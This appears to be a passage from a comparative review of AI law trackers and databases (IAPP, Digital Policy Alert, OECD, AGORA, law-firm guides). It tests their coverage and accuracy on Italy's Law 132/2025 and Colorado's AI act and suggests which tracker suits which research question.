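The IAPP, a non-profit association for people who work in privacy and AI governance, publishes Jones's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* (2023). The tracker is about eight months older than AI Watch, and only members can open it. Its public page gives the date of the last update, 6 October 2026, while AI Watch gives no such date. But the date applies to the whole tracker, and the IAPP had already published highlights of a "comprehensive update" in February 2026. The October update may therefore have changed the entries for only a few countries.

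The IAPP says its tracker covers "a subset of jurisdictions" and leaves out some initiatives even there, and it asks readers to report what is missing. The tracker's contributors include an associate at a law firm and a former summer intern, so its mix of authors is fairly similar to White & Case's.

### Databases

Digital Policy Alert, run by a Swiss non-profit since 2021, records government decisions that affect the digital economy, including AI. By its own count, it has documented over 16,000 policy changes, each based on an official source and reviewed in two steps.

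The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, keeps a database of national AI policies. *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator* puts the database at over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. National contact points, who are officials named by their governments, supply some of the records, and OECD analysts write others.

AGORA, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is an archive of legal documents. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA* page offers the documents' text with summaries and thematic tags. According to MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which reuses the data, the archive has about 1,000 documents, most of them in English and from the US federal government.

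| Tracker | Coverage | One record is | Update date | Official texts | Search and download | Access and publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 34 entries | A country or body | Copyright year only | Footnotes | List of entries | Free; law firm |
| Bird & Bird | 22 jurisdictions | A country | "Accurate up to" date on the Italy page | Link to the gazette for Italy | Colour-coded table | Free; law firm |
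| CMS | 39 jurisdictions in the menu | A country | None | List of links | Country menu, risk ratings | Free; law firm |
| HSF Kramer | Italy and the US, among others | A country | None | Laws and rulings named in the text | Sections by legal field | Free; law firm |
| Orrick | 160+ US state laws | A law | "Updated monthly" | Link for each law | Filters, PDF | Free; law firm |
| IAPP | "A subset of jurisdictions" | A jurisdiction | 6 October 2026 | Members only | Chart, map, directory | Members; non-profit association |
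| Digital Policy Alert | 60+ jurisdictions | An event | Date of each event | Link in each record | Filters, download, alerts | Free; non-profit |
| OECD | 80+ jurisdictions and bodies | A policy | Dates added and updated | Gazette reference for Italy | Filters | Free; intergovernmental |
| AGORA | About 1,000 documents, mostly US | A document or part of one | Dated versions | Full text | Search, filters, bulk download | Free; university |

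### Summaries and records

A country summary such as an AI Watch entry interprets the law in prose. Its author reads the statutes, decides what matters to a business and explains it, so a reader with no legal training can understand a foreign system in ten minutes. It can also include background that isn't in the statutes. In the Italy entry, for example, White & Case explains that the bill first had its own definition of AI, which Parliament changed after the European Commission warned that it differed from the EU's.

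The weakness is that a new law can make most of a page wrong at once. In the 2024 entry on Italy, White & Case wrote under eleven of the twelve headings that the country had no law directly regulating AI. When Italy passed one, all eleven statements became false and stayed on the page until somebody rewrote it.

A database of events avoids this problem. A record that the Italian Senate adopted a bill on 17 September 2025 will stay true even if the law changes, so the editors can add a new record and leave the old ones alone. *The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook* (Fritz and Giardini, 2025) describes this method for Digital Policy Alert, whose editors follow each measure, or "intervention", through a series of dated events. Readers get a reliable history, but they have to work out what the law now requires, and they can't tell whether a missing record means that nothing happened or that the editors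 missed an event.

Some databases and tables also have fields that someone must update, such as a law's status or start date, and these go out of date as easily as prose. Italy's contact point added *Senate Act No. 1146* (2025) to the OECD database on 3 October 2025, after Parliament had passed the law. An OECD analyst updated the record that December, when the law was already in force, but a copy from April 2026 still has the status "Proposed or under development". The OECD added a second, correct record, *Italy AI Law 132/2025* (2026), on 20 July 2026, nine months after the law took effect. White & Case had probably replaced its entry on Italy by the end of February 2026.

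Colorado is another example. In August 2025, legislators postponed the start of the state's AI act from 1 February to 30 June 2026 (Cooley, *State AI Laws*, 2026). A May 2026 copy of IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* (2024) still gives the February date, although the tracker was edited after the postponement to include a California law signed in September 2025.

A March 2026 copy of Hogan Lovells' *United States of America* page, a series of short dated cards, has the same outdated start date. Its newest event is from January 2025, so the start date was probably right when the firm wrote it. Another card describes a US "law" of March 2022 that requires companies to assess the risks of their AI systems. This appears to be the Algorithmic Accountability Act, the bill that Verma and colleagues also mistook for a law.

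### Italy's Law 132/2025 in three trackers

The Italian AI law is a good test for comparing the trackers because AI Watch, CMS and Digital Policy Alert all cover it and link to an official source.

#### AI Watch

White & Case gives the fullest account, in prose with article numbers and five footnotes. It explains that AI may support doctors and judges but not replace them, that copyright protects work made with AI only if a human contributed creatively, and that unauthorised text and data mining is now a crime. Public bodies that use personal data for medical AI research must notify the privacy regulator at least 30 days in advance.

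AI Watch's twelve headings fit the law badly. The only sentence under "Key compliance requirements" refers the reader back to the sectors "outlined above". The duties are under "Sectoral scope", where a reader in a hurry might not look.

#### CMS

CMS covers the law in a short paragraph and a list of five fields it affects, with an unexplained risk rating of "High". It omits the date the law took effect, the new deepfake offence and every other penalty. It states that the government has twelve months from entry into force to adopt its decrees, but without the start date, readers cannot work out the deadline.

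CMS has better coverage of the law's implementation and related guidance. It lists twelve tasks that the government still had to complete, from police use of AI to school curricula. It also covers official guidelines for schools (August 2025) and workplaces (December 2025), neither of which is in White & Case's entry. But CMS includes two German statutes, the KWG on banking and the ZAG on payment services, among Italy's sector rules, probably left over from the firm's text on Germany.

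#### Digital Policy Alert

Digital Policy Alert splits the law across at least six records, each about one rule at one stage. *Act on Provisions and Delegation to Government on Artificial Intelligence* covers the entry into force of a preference in public procurement, and other records cover the supervisory authorities and children's access to AI. The timeline in *Bill on Provisions and Delegation to Government on Artificial Intelligence* runs from the cabinet's approval of the draft on 23 April 2024 to entry into force on 10 October 2025. It correctly dates Parliament's final vote to 17 September, while White & Case misdates the adoption.

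The records also contain two rules that White & Case and CMS both leave out. One, in Digital Policy Alert's record on age verification, requires parental consent for children under fourteen to use AI services. Those from fourteen to eighteen can consent for themselves if the information they are given is clear. This rule would be important to a company with a chatbot for teenagers. The other is the procurement rule, which favours AI suppliers that keep strategic data in Italy.

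The procurement rule is harder to find than it should be because the editors filed its adoption under data governance, as Digital Policy Alert lists it, and its entry into force under public procurement. Filtering by one policy area returns only part of the rule's history, although each record has a timeline of the other stages.

None of the three would be enough alone for a company that has to comply. White & Case is the best place to start, and the database is a good check for omissions. The OECD's analyst agrees with White & Case rather than Norton Rose Fulbright on the disputed rule about medical research data, but only the statute can settle the question.

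### Published criticism and the publishers' interests

The only published critique of AI law trackers found so far is *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, a 2024 conference paper by the team behind AGORA, which is itself a tracker. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues argue that existing trackers tend not to explain how they choose documents, that most lack detailed data that researchers can download, and that many "appear to be maintained inconsistently, if at all". They name the IAPP, the OECD and "various legal and consultancy groups", but not AI Watch, which was then a few months old.

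The authors had a new product to promote and didn't test any rivals, but their criticisms of selection and upkeep apply to AI Watch. Their complaint about downloads matters less here, because business readers rarely need a dataset.

AGORA's method is more transparent than AI Watch's. Annotators read each document and decide which of 77 thematic codes apply, then a second person reviews their work. To test this process, Arnold and colleagues gave 21 documents to two separate pairs of annotators. Agreement was 0.83 overall on a standard measure where 1 is perfect, but only 0.43 for the worst code. A search by thematic code can therefore miss relevant documents. No comparable test of a law firm's guide has been found.

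White & Case and rival law firms have a commercial interest in their trackers, which they use to find clients. Bird & Bird invites readers to contact the firm, and CMS promises to connect them with its experts. A firm that sells advice gains if the law looks complicated, but the mistakes in AI Watch do not consistently exaggerate what companies must do. The Canada entry describes duties from a bill that never passed, while the US entry omits a real audit duty in Illinois. The commercial interest more likely affects coverage and upkeep. The non-profit IAPP has a similar interest because it sells training and certification in AI governance.

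The OECD's database relies partly on governments to report their own policies, and officials have more reason to add a new strategy than to mark an old one as lapsed. AGORA, an academic database, excludes general laws, such as those on civil rights or securities, even where they apply to AI. AI Watch lists such laws under a separate heading, which makes it more useful to a company that wants to know everything that might apply to its product.

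### Which tracker to use for which question

#### What counts as AI in a country?

AI Watch is the best choice for looking up how a country defines AI, because every full entry has a heading for the definition. The Italy pages in the Bird & Bird and CMS trackers have no such heading. In AI Watch, a reader can find in a few seconds that Italy's law adopts the EU's definitions.

#### What changed last month?

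Digital Policy Alert is the best of these trackers for following recent changes. Its *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Taha, 2026), published on 6 November, covers October 2026 and links each finding to a database record. The AI items include China's proposed export controls, a European Commission consultation on how to enforce the EU AI Act, and an Italian decree that designates the national authorities for that act. The decree shows that Italy had started to issue the legislation due that month, which neither White & Case's entry nor CMS's page covers. Readers can also set up free alerts on the subjects they follow.

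#### Which US state laws take effect on a given date?

Readers can filter Orrick's table by effective date. AI Watch groups state laws by subject, so finding laws by effective date would mean reading most of a 44-minute entry. Clifford Chance's *AI State Laws Tracker* has filters for state, status and category, but it does not advertise one for dates.

Orrick's results need a second check. Its December 2025 list of laws due to start in 2026 has headings for January, July and August but none for June, when Colorado's act was then due to take effect. It also includes general privacy statutes, so the total of 160 depends on a broad definition of AI law. WashU Law's *All AI Regulations by Jurisdiction* is a free table with the same kind of dates and links. At least one of its labels, for an Arkansas amendment, matches Orrick's word for word, so the two lists may not be independent.

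#### What does the official text say?

AGORA is the most convenient source for American federal law because it stores the full text and lets readers search it. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) also offers everything as one download, in a version dated 16 June 2026. For most other countries, Digital Policy Alert links to the official source, usually in the national language.

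A link labeled as a law can lead to an earlier version of the bill. In the PDF of Orrick's *US AI Law Tracker*, some links go to state legislatures, but one for Arizona goes to a copy on Orrick's own site with "Engrossed" in the file name. An engrossed bill is the version passed by one chamber, which the other may have changed before it became law.
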